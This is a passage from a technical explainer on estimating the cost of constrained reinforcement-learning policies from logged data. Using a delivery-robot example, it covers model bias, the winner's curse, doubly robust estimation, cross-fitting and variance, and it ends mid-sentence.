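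Other routine checks also miss the error. The model is well calibrated, because it predicts a stop at 3.8% of the logged crossings and the robot stopped at about 3.8% of them. It is also stable, because a second log would give nearly the same rate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case in which a misspecified model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the evaluators use separate samples to learn the policy and to judge it. Even then, the model can overstate the new policy's benefit by any amount.

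A missing input can make the cost look too high as well as too low. The robot's model overstates the cost of always going slow, which is actually 0.02. It understates cost only for policies that go fast more often than the behaviour policy did, but engineers who wanted quicker deliveries would propose exactly those policies. Hanna and colleagues found an error in the harmless direction when they evaluated a policy that steers a simulated object between cliffs. The true motion was linear, but they deliberately fitted it with the square and cube of each state variable and left out the variable itself. The model's estimate converged to a wrong value that made the policy look worse than it was. They note that an error in the other direction would have been more dangerous.

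### Actions that are rare or absent in the log

If the behaviour policy never took an action, the predicted cost of that action comes entirely from an assumption. For example, Hanna and colleagues assumed for their hill-climbing car that an untried action changes nothing, which means it would never cause a collision.

Suppose the delivery robot had always gone slow, so that the log contains no fast crossings. The estimate for the target policy then depends on what the engineers enter for the missing stop rate:

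| Assumed stop rate at fast speed | Estimated cost of the target policy | Verdict at a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as if untried actions were safe | 0.01 | pass |
| 0.02, the average rate in the log | 0.02 | pass |
| 1, the worst case | 0.51 | fail |

Only the worst case gives the right verdict, and it would also reject the policy if fast crossings were perfectly safe.

A few examples of an action are not always enough to remove this problem. Most flexible models use regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values small so that the model does not chase noise. Bastani and colleagues explain that it pushes estimates towards zero where data are thin. In ridge regression, one of the simplest forms, the fitted stop rate for speed $a$ is

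$$\hat c_a=\frac{\text{stops at speed }a}{n_a+\lambda}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of logged crossings at that speed and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the average log of 1,000 crossings, with 20 stops in 100 fast crossings and 18 in 900 slow ones, a penalty of $\lambda=25$ lowers the fast rate from 0.20 to 0.16 but the slow rate only from 0.02 to 0.0195. The target policy's estimated cost is then 0.09, a false pass. The model is off by 0.02 for the target policy but by less than 0.005 for the behaviour policy, so a test on held-out logged crossings would find little wrong.

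This model includes speed and can represent the true rates exactly, so it is not misspecified. Bastani and colleagues use a ridge regression to show that large false gains can occur even with a correct model class and all the safeguards in their first example. When the quantity is a cost, zero is the best possible value, so shrinking every rate towards zero always biases the estimate towards a pass. More data fixes the problem in this case. With 100,000 crossings and the same penalty, the robot's estimate rises to 0.11.

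### Rare events that an average hides

Many cost functions record only whether the system has crossed a threshold. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), for instance, sets the cost to 1 when a measure of violation is above zero and to 0 otherwise. A model can predict the next state very well on average and still be wrong about how often the system crosses such a threshold.

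Suppose the robot's distance from the pedestrians it passes is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a distance of zero or less means a collision. About 2.3% of passes then end in a collision. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the mean distance, so in simulation the robot passes every pedestrian at 1 metre and never hits anyone. More data makes the predicted mean more precise but leaves the predicted collision rate at zero. A model that also predicts the spread would do better, but its predicted collision rate is sensitive to small errors in the spread. If the model's standard deviation is 0.4 metres instead of 0.5, the predicted rate falls to 0.6%, about a quarter of the true rate.

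The log may also contain no examples of the event. If an event happens once in 1,000 crossings on average, a log of 1,000 crossings has a 37% chance of containing no examples, and a model fitted to that log would have no data from which to predict the event. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* addresses datasets with no unsafe samples. Its method adds a description of the constraint to the data, because safe samples alone are not enough to determine where the cost begins.

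*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) handles sparse costs by predicting the whole distribution of the total cost, not just its average. It then discards some of the lowest predicted values to counter the tendency to underestimate the cost. This helps when a dangerous outcome occurs often enough in the data to learn from, but it cannot make up for an outcome that never occurs there.

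### Learning targets made from other estimates

In fitted Q evaluation, the regression target for a state includes the predicted cost-to-go of the next state. If that prediction is too low, the error passes to every state that leads there. Suppose a corridor leads to a dangerous crossing whose true cost-to-go is 1.0, but the model predicts 0.6 because the log contains few visits to the crossing. With $\gamma=0.99$, the model predicts 0.54 for the state ten steps earlier, where the true value is 0.90. Extra data on the corridor does not correct this error, because it comes from the prediction at the crossing.

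The residuals are all zero along the corridor, because each prediction agrees exactly with the next one. The problem appears in the residuals only when the robot reaches the crossing. The average residual over the log can therefore be small even when the cost predicted at the start is off by 40%.

Searching for low-cost actions favors estimates that are too low, as the earlier inequality for the minimum of noisy estimates implies, so errors that are equally likely to be high or low no longer tend to cancel. For two actions with the same true cost and independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate is on average $0.56\sigma$ below the truth. If the learning target at every step uses the lower estimate, the shortfalls add up to $5.6\sigma$ over ten undiscounted steps. Fitted Q evaluation avoids this bias by averaging the predictions with the target policy's probabilities,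 but only if the policy was not chosen using estimates with the same errors.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for SAC-Lag, a constrained algorithm that keeps learning from data gathered by its earlier policies. In two control tasks, they compared its predicted cost with the average over 100 episodes run under the current policy. The predictions were far too low, and the policies violated the constraint. The algorithm's penalty on cost makes the problem worse because it rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when the estimate is below it. An underestimate can therefore lower the penalty while the policy is breaking the limit.

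Gao and colleagues found similar underestimates in two algorithms that update each policy with data from that same policy, so old data cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the frequent violations during training to these underestimates. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), is meant to correct the underestimates. It stores unsafe states that the policy recently reached and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. A balancing factor reduces the extra cost when the estimate becomes too high.

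Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks with a speed limit. They ran each method with six random seeds, for 10 million steps per run, with a cost limit of 25. MICE had far fewer violations than the comparison algorithms, and none in the locomotion tasks, with similar or better rewards. Its predicted costs were close to the average costs over 1,000 real episodes.

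These results support the link between low estimates and violations but do not isolate it, because the extra cost also makes the constraint stricter, which could reduce violations even if the original estimates had been correct. In one comparison, replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered rewards, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. Raising the estimated cost everywhere therefore does not reproduce the benefit of raising it near known danger.

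An evaluator with only a log cannot use MICE unmodified, because its balancing factor depends on the true cost-to-go, which Gao and colleagues approximate by running the current policy. They suggest building MICE's memory from an existing dataset when unsafe exploration is too expensive, but the dataset would not supply the true cost-to-go.

### Choosing the policy by its estimated cost

Even an unbiased estimator gives a biased answer for a policy that was selected because its estimate was low. Suppose engineers compare 20 policies that all have a true cost of 0.11, and that the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations below zero, so

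$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_k\hat J_k\right]\approx0.11-1.87\times0.02\approx0.073$$

A single policy's estimate has a 31% chance of being 0.10 or lower, and the chance that at least one of the 20 estimates is that low is over 99.9%. With 100 candidates, the lowest estimate averages 0.06.

Researchers call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the direction of this bias from Jensen's inequality. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that its size can be measured by comparing the winning estimate with either the best true value among all the options or the true value of the option that won. A constraint check needs the second comparison because the winning option is the policy that will run.

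If the errors are only sampling noise, a separate log solves the problem. The new estimate for the chosen policy averages 0.11 again, and the chance of a false pass returns to 31%. A second log does not help when the bias comes from the model. Suppose the engineers use the robot's cost model that leaves out speed, and they want the quickest deliveries the limit allows. The model estimates a cost of 0.038 for every policy, so they choose the one that goes fast at every crossing, which has a true cost of 0.20. When they fit the same kind of model to a new log, it predicts about 0.038 again.

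Bastani and colleagues show how large such errors can be. They found 55 papers from the past decade in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and 53 of them had evaluated the policy with a model. They also simulated a well-known application in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

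The simulation shows that a model-based evaluation could have produced gains as large as the published ones even if there had been none. It does not show that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the research groups established gains using estimates that did not rely on a model. The selected estimate in the simulation was too high because employment is a benefit. When the outcome is a cost, the same process makes the estimate too low.

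Importance sampling on separate data avoids this bias. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) withholds the test outcomes from the optimiser, then reweights them to evaluate the chosen policy. This estimate still has variance, so the method also favours policies whose improvement such an estimate could detect.

The alternative is to build a margin into the search. Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1, using logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories. In one series the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.09, just within the limit, and in the other 0.11, just above it. They compared several ways to learn a new policy:

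- **Solving a fitted model.** An exact solver found the best policy in a table of estimated transitions and costs. With few trajectories, this policy severely violated the constraint, because the solver exploited states and actions with little data.
- **Staying close to the data with a point estimate of cost.** This reduced violations when the behaviour policy was safe. When the behaviour policy broke the limit, the new policies did too.
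- **Staying close to the data with an upper bound on cost.** This version, COptiDICE, generally met the limit in both series, although it gave up some reward when the log was very small.

COptiDICE estimates cost by averaging the logged costs, weighted by learned occupancy ratios. To get an upper bound, it reweights the logged samples to make this average as high as possible, with a setting $\epsilon$ limiting how far the reweighting can move from the original data. The calculation takes the learned ratios as given, so it allows for chance variation in the log but not fully for errors in the ratios.

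In simulated robot tasks, the version with a point estimate frequently violated the constraint, while COptiDICE did so less often. But Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, later ran COptiDICE on the 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, and its average cost was above the limit in 25 of them.

### Weights that correct the actions but not the states

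Kim and colleagues also explain why several newer methods from the same family cannot evaluate cost at all. These methods train more reliably because they use a semi-gradient, which means that they hold the next state's value fixed while they adjust the value of the current state. The change has a side effect on the learned weights $w(s,a)$, which now satisfy

$$\sum_a w(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)=1\qquad\text{for every state }s$$

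An occupancy ratio would not satisfy this in general, because the target policy visits some states more often than the behaviour policy did and others less often. The weights compare the two policies' action probabilities within each state. Kim and colleagues call the result a policy correction. Averaging the logged costs with these weights estimates the cost of the target policy's actions in the states the behaviour policy visited.

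Suppose instead that the robot first chooses between a main road and an alley, and then always crosses at the same speed. The chance of a stop is 0.02 at the main-road crossing and 0.20 at the alley crossing. The behaviour policy takes the alley 10% of the time and the target policy takes it 50% of the time. Both policies act identically at the crossing, so the policy correction is 1 and the estimated cost is 0.038. Weighting by the correct occupancy ratio, which is $0.5/0.1=5$ for the alley crossing, gives the true cost of 0.11.

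Kim and colleagues checked this on three simulated robots by comparing estimated returns with real ones. They measured reward rather than cost, but the weights are the same for both. The table gives the root mean squared error for the policy correction alone and after a second optimisation that recovers how often the new policy visits each state.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
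| Policy correction alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With state visits recovered | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |

With the recovered ratios, their constrained algorithm kept its average cost below the limit in all 38 benchmark tasks, though sometimes by only 1% or 2% of the limit. The error in the policy correction also makes cost look low when the target policy goes to more dangerous states than the behaviour policy did, and high when it avoids them.

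### Wrong cost labels

The errors so far leave the logged costs correct, but these costs can also be wrong. If a detector misses 30% of the robot's emergency stops, the target policy's apparent cost falls from 0.11 to 0.077. Importance sampling also converges to 0.077 because it reweights the recorded costs. Adding weighted residuals to a model's prediction doesn't correct the error, since each residual contains the same recorded cost. If the model fits the wrong labels perfectly, its residuals average zero, so they add no correction.

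Engineers could review a sample of crossings by hand, measure the share of missed stops and scale the estimate up. Here $0.077/0.7$ recovers 0.11. But this works only if the detector misses the same share of stops everywhere. Suppose it misses half of the stops at fast speed and none at slow speed. It then misses 26% of stops under the behaviour policy but 45% under the target policy. The target policy's recorded cost is 0.06, and correcting it with the log's 26% miss rate gives only 0.081, so the policy still appears to satisfy the constraint.

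In some systems the cost label is itself a prediction. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn a cost function from people's feedback on whole trajectories, which they treat as classifying individual states from noisy labels. *TraCeS* (2025) uses trajectories that people accept or reject. A rejection shows that a violation occurred but not when, so the method learns how much each step contributed.

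Chirra and colleagues report performance close to that of an algorithm given the true cost function. Their benchmarks provide a true cost for comparison, and *TraCeS* also uses a known cost to generate labels for its main tests. Outside a benchmark, the true cost may not be available to check for harms that the learned cost misses.

### Which errors more data removes

More logs from the same behaviour policy reduce some of these errors and leave others unchanged.

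| Source of error | Effect of more data |
|---|---|
| Missing input | Error remains |
| Action that the behaviour policy never takes | Error remains |
| Rare action whose estimate a fixed penalty shrinks | Error shrinks |
| Rare event absent from a small log | Error shrinks as examples appear |
| Model that predicts only the average next state | Error remains |
| Low prediction used as a learning target | Depends on what caused the low prediction |
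| Selection among noisy estimates | Error shrinks; with 100 times the data, the lowest of the 20 estimates averages 0.106 |
| Selection using a biased model | Error remains |
| Weights that correct only the actions | Error remains |
| Missed cost labels | Error remains |

A larger class of models does not always reduce the remaining errors. Fitted Q evaluation needs a class that contains the update of every function in it, a condition called Bellman completeness. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a function to the class can break this condition. A class that contains only the true cost-to-go is complete because the update leaves that function unchanged, but a class with a second function must also contain that function's update.

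Their own algorithm does not require completeness, but it does require good coverage, a class that contains the true cost-to-go of every candidate policy, and another class that contains the occupancy ratio of an optimal policy. Under these conditions its errors shrink as the data grow, and learning against a slightly stricter limit can produce a policy that meets the real limit. The stricter limit does not protect against a missing input of unknown importance. For the robot's model without speed, the limit would have to be below 0.038 to reject the target policy.

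## Correcting the model with weighted residuals: the doubly robust estimator

The delivery robot's cost model leaves out speed and predicts 0.038 stops per crossing for the target policy, whose true cost is 0.11. The error is visible in the log, where fast crossings end in a stop 20% of the time, far more often than the model predicts. But only a tenth of the logged crossings are fast, and slightly high predictions for the slow ones cancel out these errors on average. The errors would no longer cancel if fast crossings were weighted to match how often the target policy uses them. The doubly robust estimator therefore starts from the model's prediction and adds the model's errors on the logged data, multiplied by importance weights.

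### One step

For one-step episodes the estimator is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+\rho_i\left(c_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy. The second is the difference between the observed and the predicted cost of the logged action, times the importance weight. For the robot, the corrections average as follows:

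| | Share of the log | Weight | Average observed minus predicted cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 5 | +0.162 | +0.081 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.556 | −0.018 | −0.009 |

The total correction is 0.072, which raises the estimate from 0.038 to the true cost of 0.11. A worse model would get a larger correction. If it predicted 0.5 stops at every crossing, the correction would average −0.39.

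Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) introduced this formula to policy evaluation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, and credited its form to work on regression by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. They tested it on nine public classification datasets with 214 to 20,000 examples. The policy was a classifier, a wrong label had a cost of 1, and the log recorded the cost of only one randomly chosen label per example. A linear cost model alone gave badly biased estimates. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error.

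### Several steps

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to longer episodes by treating each step as a one-step problem whose outcome is the cost now plus an estimate of everything that follows. The calculation runs backwards from the end of a trajectory. Set $D_{H+1}=0$, and for $t=H,\ldots,1$ compute

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(c_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The estimate for the trajectory is $D_1$, and the estimate for the dataset is the average of $D_1$ over all trajectories.

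The recursion can be unrolled into a sum. The residual is $\delta_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$, so

$$D_t-\hat V(s_t)=\rho_t\left[\delta_t+\gamma\left(D_{t+1}-\hat V(s_{t+1})\right)\right]$$

Substituting the same equation for each later step gives

$$D_1=\hat V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}\,\delta_t$$

Thomas and Brunskill derive this summed form without assuming a known horizon, so it also applies when episodes differ in length.

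Consider a trajectory of two steps with no discount and these values:

| Step | Weight $\rho_t$ | Cost $c_t$ | $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ | $\hat V(s_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The recursive form starts with the second step:

$$D_2=0.35+1.5\,(1-0.4)=1.25,\qquad D_1=0.25+2\,(0+1.25-0.3)=2.15$$

For the summed form, the residuals are $\delta_1=0+0.35-0.3=0.05$ and $\delta_2=1-0.4=0.6$, and the cumulative weights are 2 and $2\times1.5=3$:

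$$D_1=0.25+2\times0.05+3\times0.6=2.15$$

Importance sampling multiplies the single cost of 1 by its cumulative weight and gives 3.

### Why a wrong model adds no bias

The proof combines two earlier results. First, cumulative weights turn averages over the behaviour policy's data into averages under the target policy, so $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho_{1:t}\,\delta_t]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta_t]$ for every residual. Second, the expected sum of discounted residuals along the target policy's real path equals the true cost minus the predicted cost. Therefore

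$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[D_1]=\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_1)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t\right]=\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_1)]+J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_1)]=J(\pi)$$

The model's predictions cancel, so the result holds whether they come from a neural network, a table or a guess. The cancellation requires $\hat V(s)$ to be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ under the target policy, so it fails if the evaluator fits $\hat V$ separately. The weights must also be exact, and the log must cover the target policy's actions.

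If the log contains no fast crossings, it has no residuals for correcting the model at that speed. The doubly robust estimate then depends on the model's assumed stop rate for fast crossings, just as the model-based estimate does.

Thomas and Brunskill reach the same estimator through control variates, a general technique for reducing noise. To estimate the mean of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a related quantity and adds back that quantity's mean. They start from step-wise importance sampling and subtract the weighted costs that the model predicts. The mean of these predictions is unknown, so they add back an estimate of it that depends on one action fewer. That estimate is noisy too, and they correct it in the same way until they reach the start of the episode. Collecting the terms gives

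$$D_1=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\rho_{1:t}\,c_t-\left(\rho_{1:t}\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-\rho_{1:t-1}\hat V(s_t)\right)\right],\qquad\rho_{1:0}=1$$

The inner bracket averages to zero because $\rho_t\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ averages to $\hat V(s_t)$ in every state. If $\hat Q=0$ everywhere, the estimator reduces to step-wise importance sampling. In the worked trajectory, the inner brackets are $0.6-0.25=0.35$ and $1.2-0.7=0.5$, and subtracting both from 3 gives 2.15 again.

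### Estimates outside the possible range

The estimate of 2.15 is impossible for a two-step episode if no step can cost more than 1. If neither step in the example had a cost, the estimate would be $0-0.85=-0.85$, which is also impossible. An importance sampling estimate can also exceed the highest possible cost, but it is never negative when costs are non-negative. Impossible values for a single trajectory are harmless because the estimator is right only on average, so high values have to balance low ones.

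Cropping each trajectory's estimate to the possible range upsets that balance. In the robot example, with the model that omits speed, a fast crossing with a stop has an estimate of $0.038+5\times0.962=4.85$, and a fast crossing without one has an estimate of $-0.15$. Cropping these to 1 and 0 lowers the average from 0.11 to 0.045, so the policy falsely passes. Cropping only the final average to between 0 and 1 is safer because it never moves an estimate further from the truth, though it can still introduce bias.

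### When the weights are estimates too

The name "doubly robust" applies when the evaluator has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. Dudík and colleagues explain that the estimator is accurate if either the cost model or the estimated probabilities are accurate. If the model is right, its errors average zero for every action, and they still average zero when multiplied by wrong weights. If the weights are right, the proof above applies.

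Suppose the evaluator takes the robot's behaviour policy from an outdated settings file, which says that it went fast at 20% of crossings instead of 10%. The weights are then 2.5 for fast and 0.625 for slow, and the estimates average:

| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no model | 0.11 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust, model without speed | 0.11 | 0.068 |
| Doubly robust, correct model | 0.11 | 0.11 |

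When the model and the weights are both wrong, the estimate can give a false pass, as it does here. Jiang and Li assume the action probabilities are known and use the model only to reduce variance. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose designers set the probabilities, but not for physicians, who do not record theirs.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses the doubly robust estimator in a hospital setting. The researchers model the clinicians' policy on one part of the data, train a separate fitted Q evaluation model for each target policy, and apply the estimator to held-out patients. They clip the importance weights, which limits the noise but can introduce bias, so they repeat the calculation without clipping as a check.

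### Keeping the model's data apart from the correction data

The proof assumes that the model is fixed before the evaluator looks at the data used to correct it. A model fitted to those same data partly fits their noise, so its errors on them are smaller than on new data. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), which estimates how treatment effects differ between patients, warns that such errors may be too small to provide the intended correction.

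In an extreme case, the model memorises the log, predicting the recorded outcome for the speed the robot used at each crossing and zero for the other speed. Every residual on the log is then zero, so the doubly robust estimate equals the model's, $0.5\times0.038=0.019$. The policy still appears to satisfy the constraint, even though the weights are correct.

The following procedure avoids this problem:

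1. Divide the trajectories at random into model data and correction data. Keep each trajectory whole.
2. Fit $\hat Q$ on the model data, and compute $\hat V$ by averaging $\hat Q$ with the target policy's probabilities.
3. For each trajectory in the correction data, compute the weights, the residuals and $D_1$.
4. Average the values of $D_1$. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number is the standard error.

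Simple splitting excludes the data used to fit the model from the final average. Jiang and Li instead use *k*-fold splitting, a form of cross-fitting. They divide the data into *k* parts, compute a doubly robust estimate on each part with a model fitted on the others, and average the results. Each estimate is unbiased, so the average is too, and every trajectory contributes to it. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating debt-collection policies, also cross-fits the model in its doubly robust estimator, using two folds.

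As with importance sampling, the target policy must be independent of the correction data, but the policy and the model can share data. Engineers who learn a policy from one part of a log can therefore fit $\hat Q$ on that part and keep the rest for the correction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a minimum workflow for applied studies that includes cross-fitting flexible models and reserving data to evaluate a learned policy.

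Splitting the data is not always necessary. Thomas and Brunskill found that their doubly robust estimators did best when they used all the data both to fit the model and to correct it, although this invalidated the theoretical guarantees. Their models were tables for small problems, so a single trajectory probably had little influence on its own prediction. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that an evaluator can skip splitting if the fitted functions satisfy a Donsker condition, a limit on their complexity that flexible machine-learning models may not meet.

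When a model has many inputs, even a little training can be too much. Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction*, give an example where every outcome is the same constant $c$ and the target policy is identical to the behaviour policy. They train a small linear network for one step of gradient descent and then apply the doubly robust estimator to the training data. With $K$ actions, a learning rate of $\eta$ and $\phi$ observations per input, the estimate converges to

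$$c\left(1-\frac{\eta\,(K-1)}{\phi}\right)$$

as the numbers of observations and inputs grow together. With two actions, a learning rate of 0.1 and two observations per input, it ends up 5% below the truth. If $c$ is a cost, this error favours a pass.

Jain and colleagues propose a correction for each observation's influence on its own prediction, which makes splitting the data unnecessary. In simulations with 2,048 inputs and 4,096 observations, reusing the data gave an absolute bias of 0.0149, and their correction reduced it to 0.0006. Ten-fold cross-fitting was about as accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.0185 against 0.0183 for the corrected estimator. Their proof covers only one-step problems with normally distributed inputs and a known behaviour policy that ignores the state, so cross-fitting remains the more general solution.

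### Jiang and Li's experiments

Jiang and Li tested the estimator in 2016 on three tasks, measuring reward. In each task they learned a policy from training data and mixed it with the random behaviour policy in various proportions to get target policies at different distances from the logged behaviour. They compared the doubly robust estimator with the model-based estimate, step-wise importance sampling, and weighted importance sampling, which divides the weights by their average.

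In Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, episodes had 100 steps, and the researchers used 2,000 trajectories for learning the policy and 5,000 for evaluation. The model was a table of rounded positions and speeds. With a suitable split of the data between fitting the model and correcting it, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than both forms of importance sampling for all four target policies, even though importance sampling used all 5,000 trajectories. A version that replaced the model with a constant guess also beat importance sampling most of the time.

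Sailing is a navigation task on a 10-by-10 grid with random wind. The data were 1,000 trajectories for learning and 2,500 for evaluation. Weighted importance sampling was as good as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies. For another, the doubly robust estimator was clearly better than every alternative, including the model, and two-fold splitting improved it further. The model's estimates were highly competitive in these experiments, which Thomas and Brunskill cite as a case where a model-based estimate did better than a doubly robust one.

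The third task used a 1998 dataset of messages to potential donors, with 12 possible actions and 22 steps per trajectory. Because the true value of a new policy was unknown, Jiang and Li fitted a simulator to the data, treated it as the real system, and generated 3,754 trajectories from it. The evaluation model had the same structure as the simulator, so it predicted transitions almost perfectly, but it predicted rewards from only three of the five state variables.

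For this task they used a variant that assumes the model's transitions are correct. Written in terms of cost, it replaces the residual with $c_t-\hat c(s_t,a_t)$, the error in the immediate cost alone. The variant was the best estimator for every target policy. It beat weighted importance sampling when the target policy was far from the behaviour policy, and it beat the model when the two policies were close.

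The variant is risky for checking a constraint because it never corrects errors in the model's transitions. In the earlier example of the permanently faulty machine, the model predicts the cost of each state correctly, so the variant's correction is zero and its estimate stays at 63.4. The ordinary doubly robust estimator adds the full residuals and gives the true cost of 100.

### Choosing a policy with a margin of caution

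Jiang and Li also tested whether the estimator helps to choose a better policy safely. They used Mountain Car again, with datasets of up to 5,000 trajectories. Four ways of dividing the data and ten mixing proportions gave 40 candidate policies. Each candidate had a score, computed on data that had not been used to learn it:

$$\text{estimated value}-C\times\text{standard error}$$

The procedure selected the candidate with the highest score, or kept the behaviour policy if no score exceeded that policy's value. The constant $C$ sets the margin of caution. For a constraint, one would add the margin to the estimated cost and require the total to stay below the limit.

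In the first run, the learned policies were mostly good. The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, whose estimates were too noisy to justify accepting policies that differed much from the behaviour policy. Both estimators did best with $C=0$, because almost any change was an improvement.

The doubly robust estimator allowed larger improvements in the first run, but that run could not show whether the procedure was safe. Jiang and Li therefore ran it again with candidate policies trained to minimise reward, which made them worse than the behaviour policy. Both estimators became less safe as the margin shrank. At the same $C$, the doubly robust estimator was as safe as importance sampling, and possibly safer with 5,000 trajectories.

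A margin also helps in the earlier example, where 20 policies all slightly exceed the limit and at least one almost certainly passes on its estimate alone. A margin of one standard error reduces the chance that any of them passes to 75%, and a margin of two reduces it to 12%. A margin helps much less when a model-based estimate is biased, because the standard error doesn't include the bias.

Jiang and Li computed their margins from a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality is a strict alternative that uses the full range of possible estimates, which is 5 for a single robot crossing. With 1,000 crossings and 95% confidence, it would give a margin of 0.21, twice the limit.

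The normal approximation is unreliable when the log contains few of the events that matter. In a log of 50 crossings, there is a 36% chance that no fast crossing ends in a stop. Suppose the log has five fast crossings without a stop and 45 slow crossings with one stop, and the evaluator corrects the model that omits speed, which was fitted on separate data. The doubly robust estimate is 0.011, with a standard error of 0.014. Even after adding two standard errors, the total is below 0.04, and the policy passes.

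## How much variance the correction removes

With exact weights, the doubly robust estimator is right on average whatever the cost model predicts, so the only benefit of a better model is a less noisy estimate. The size of that benefit depends on how much of the noise comes from the model's errors, and when the cost is a rare event, most of the noise usually comes from other sources.

### Where the variance comes from

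Jiang and Li derive the variance one step at a time. Let $\Delta_t=\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the model's error and $c(s_t,a_t)$ the true expected cost of the step. Adding and subtracting the true values in the recursion for $D_t$ gives

$$D_t=V(s_t)+\left[\hat V(s_t)-V(s_t)-\rho_t\Delta_t\right]+\rho_t\left[c_t-c(s_t,a_t)\right]+\gamma\rho_t\left[D_{t+1}-\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]\right]$$

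The model-error bracket averages to zero in every state, and the last two brackets average to zero after every action, so the variances of the pieces add up. With a subscript $t$ for "given the states and actions before step $t$", the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}_t[D_t]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t[V(s_t)]}_{\text{state spread}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}[\rho_t\Delta_t\mid s_t]\big]}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}[c_t\mid s_t,a_t]\big]}_{\text{cost noise}}+\underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{t+1}[D_{t+1}]\big]}_{\text{later steps}}$$

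The state spread arises because some states are more dangerous than others and the log contains a random sample of them. The model-error term arises because the behaviour policy chooses actions at random, and the action determines which of the model's errors enters the estimate and with what weight. Cost noise is the randomness left in the cost once the state and action are known. The last term is the variance of the next step, including the randomness in which state comes next, multiplied by the squared weight.

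At each step, only the model-error term depends on the model. Step-wise importance sampling is the case $\hat Q=0$, where the error is $\Delta_t=-Q(s_t,a_t)$.

Jiang and Li's proof also assumes that the noise in the cost is independent of the next state. This assumption fails if a collision ends the episode, because the collision adds a cost and prevents later ones. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* avoids the assumption by taking the variance of the sum of the cost and the next state's cost-to-go.

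### The variance for one crossing

The delivery robot's crossings have a single state and a single step, so only the model-error and cost-noise terms remain. The cost-noise term is $0.1\times25\times0.16+0.9\times0.309\times0.0196\approx0.405$ whichever model is used. The last two columns of the table are for a log of 1,000 crossings.

| Cost model | Model-error term | Total variance | Standard error | False pass |
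|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (importance sampling) | 0.088 | 0.493 | 0.022 | 34% |
| Without speed | 0.061 | 0.466 | 0.022 | 33% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.405 | 0.020 | 32% |

The model without speed removes 6% of the variance, and a perfect model removes 18%. Reducing the chance of a false pass to 5% would take about 13,400 crossings with importance sampling and 11,000 with a perfect model.

### When a model adds noise

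A bad model can make the estimate noisier than it would be with no model. In a one-step problem this happens when, on average over states,

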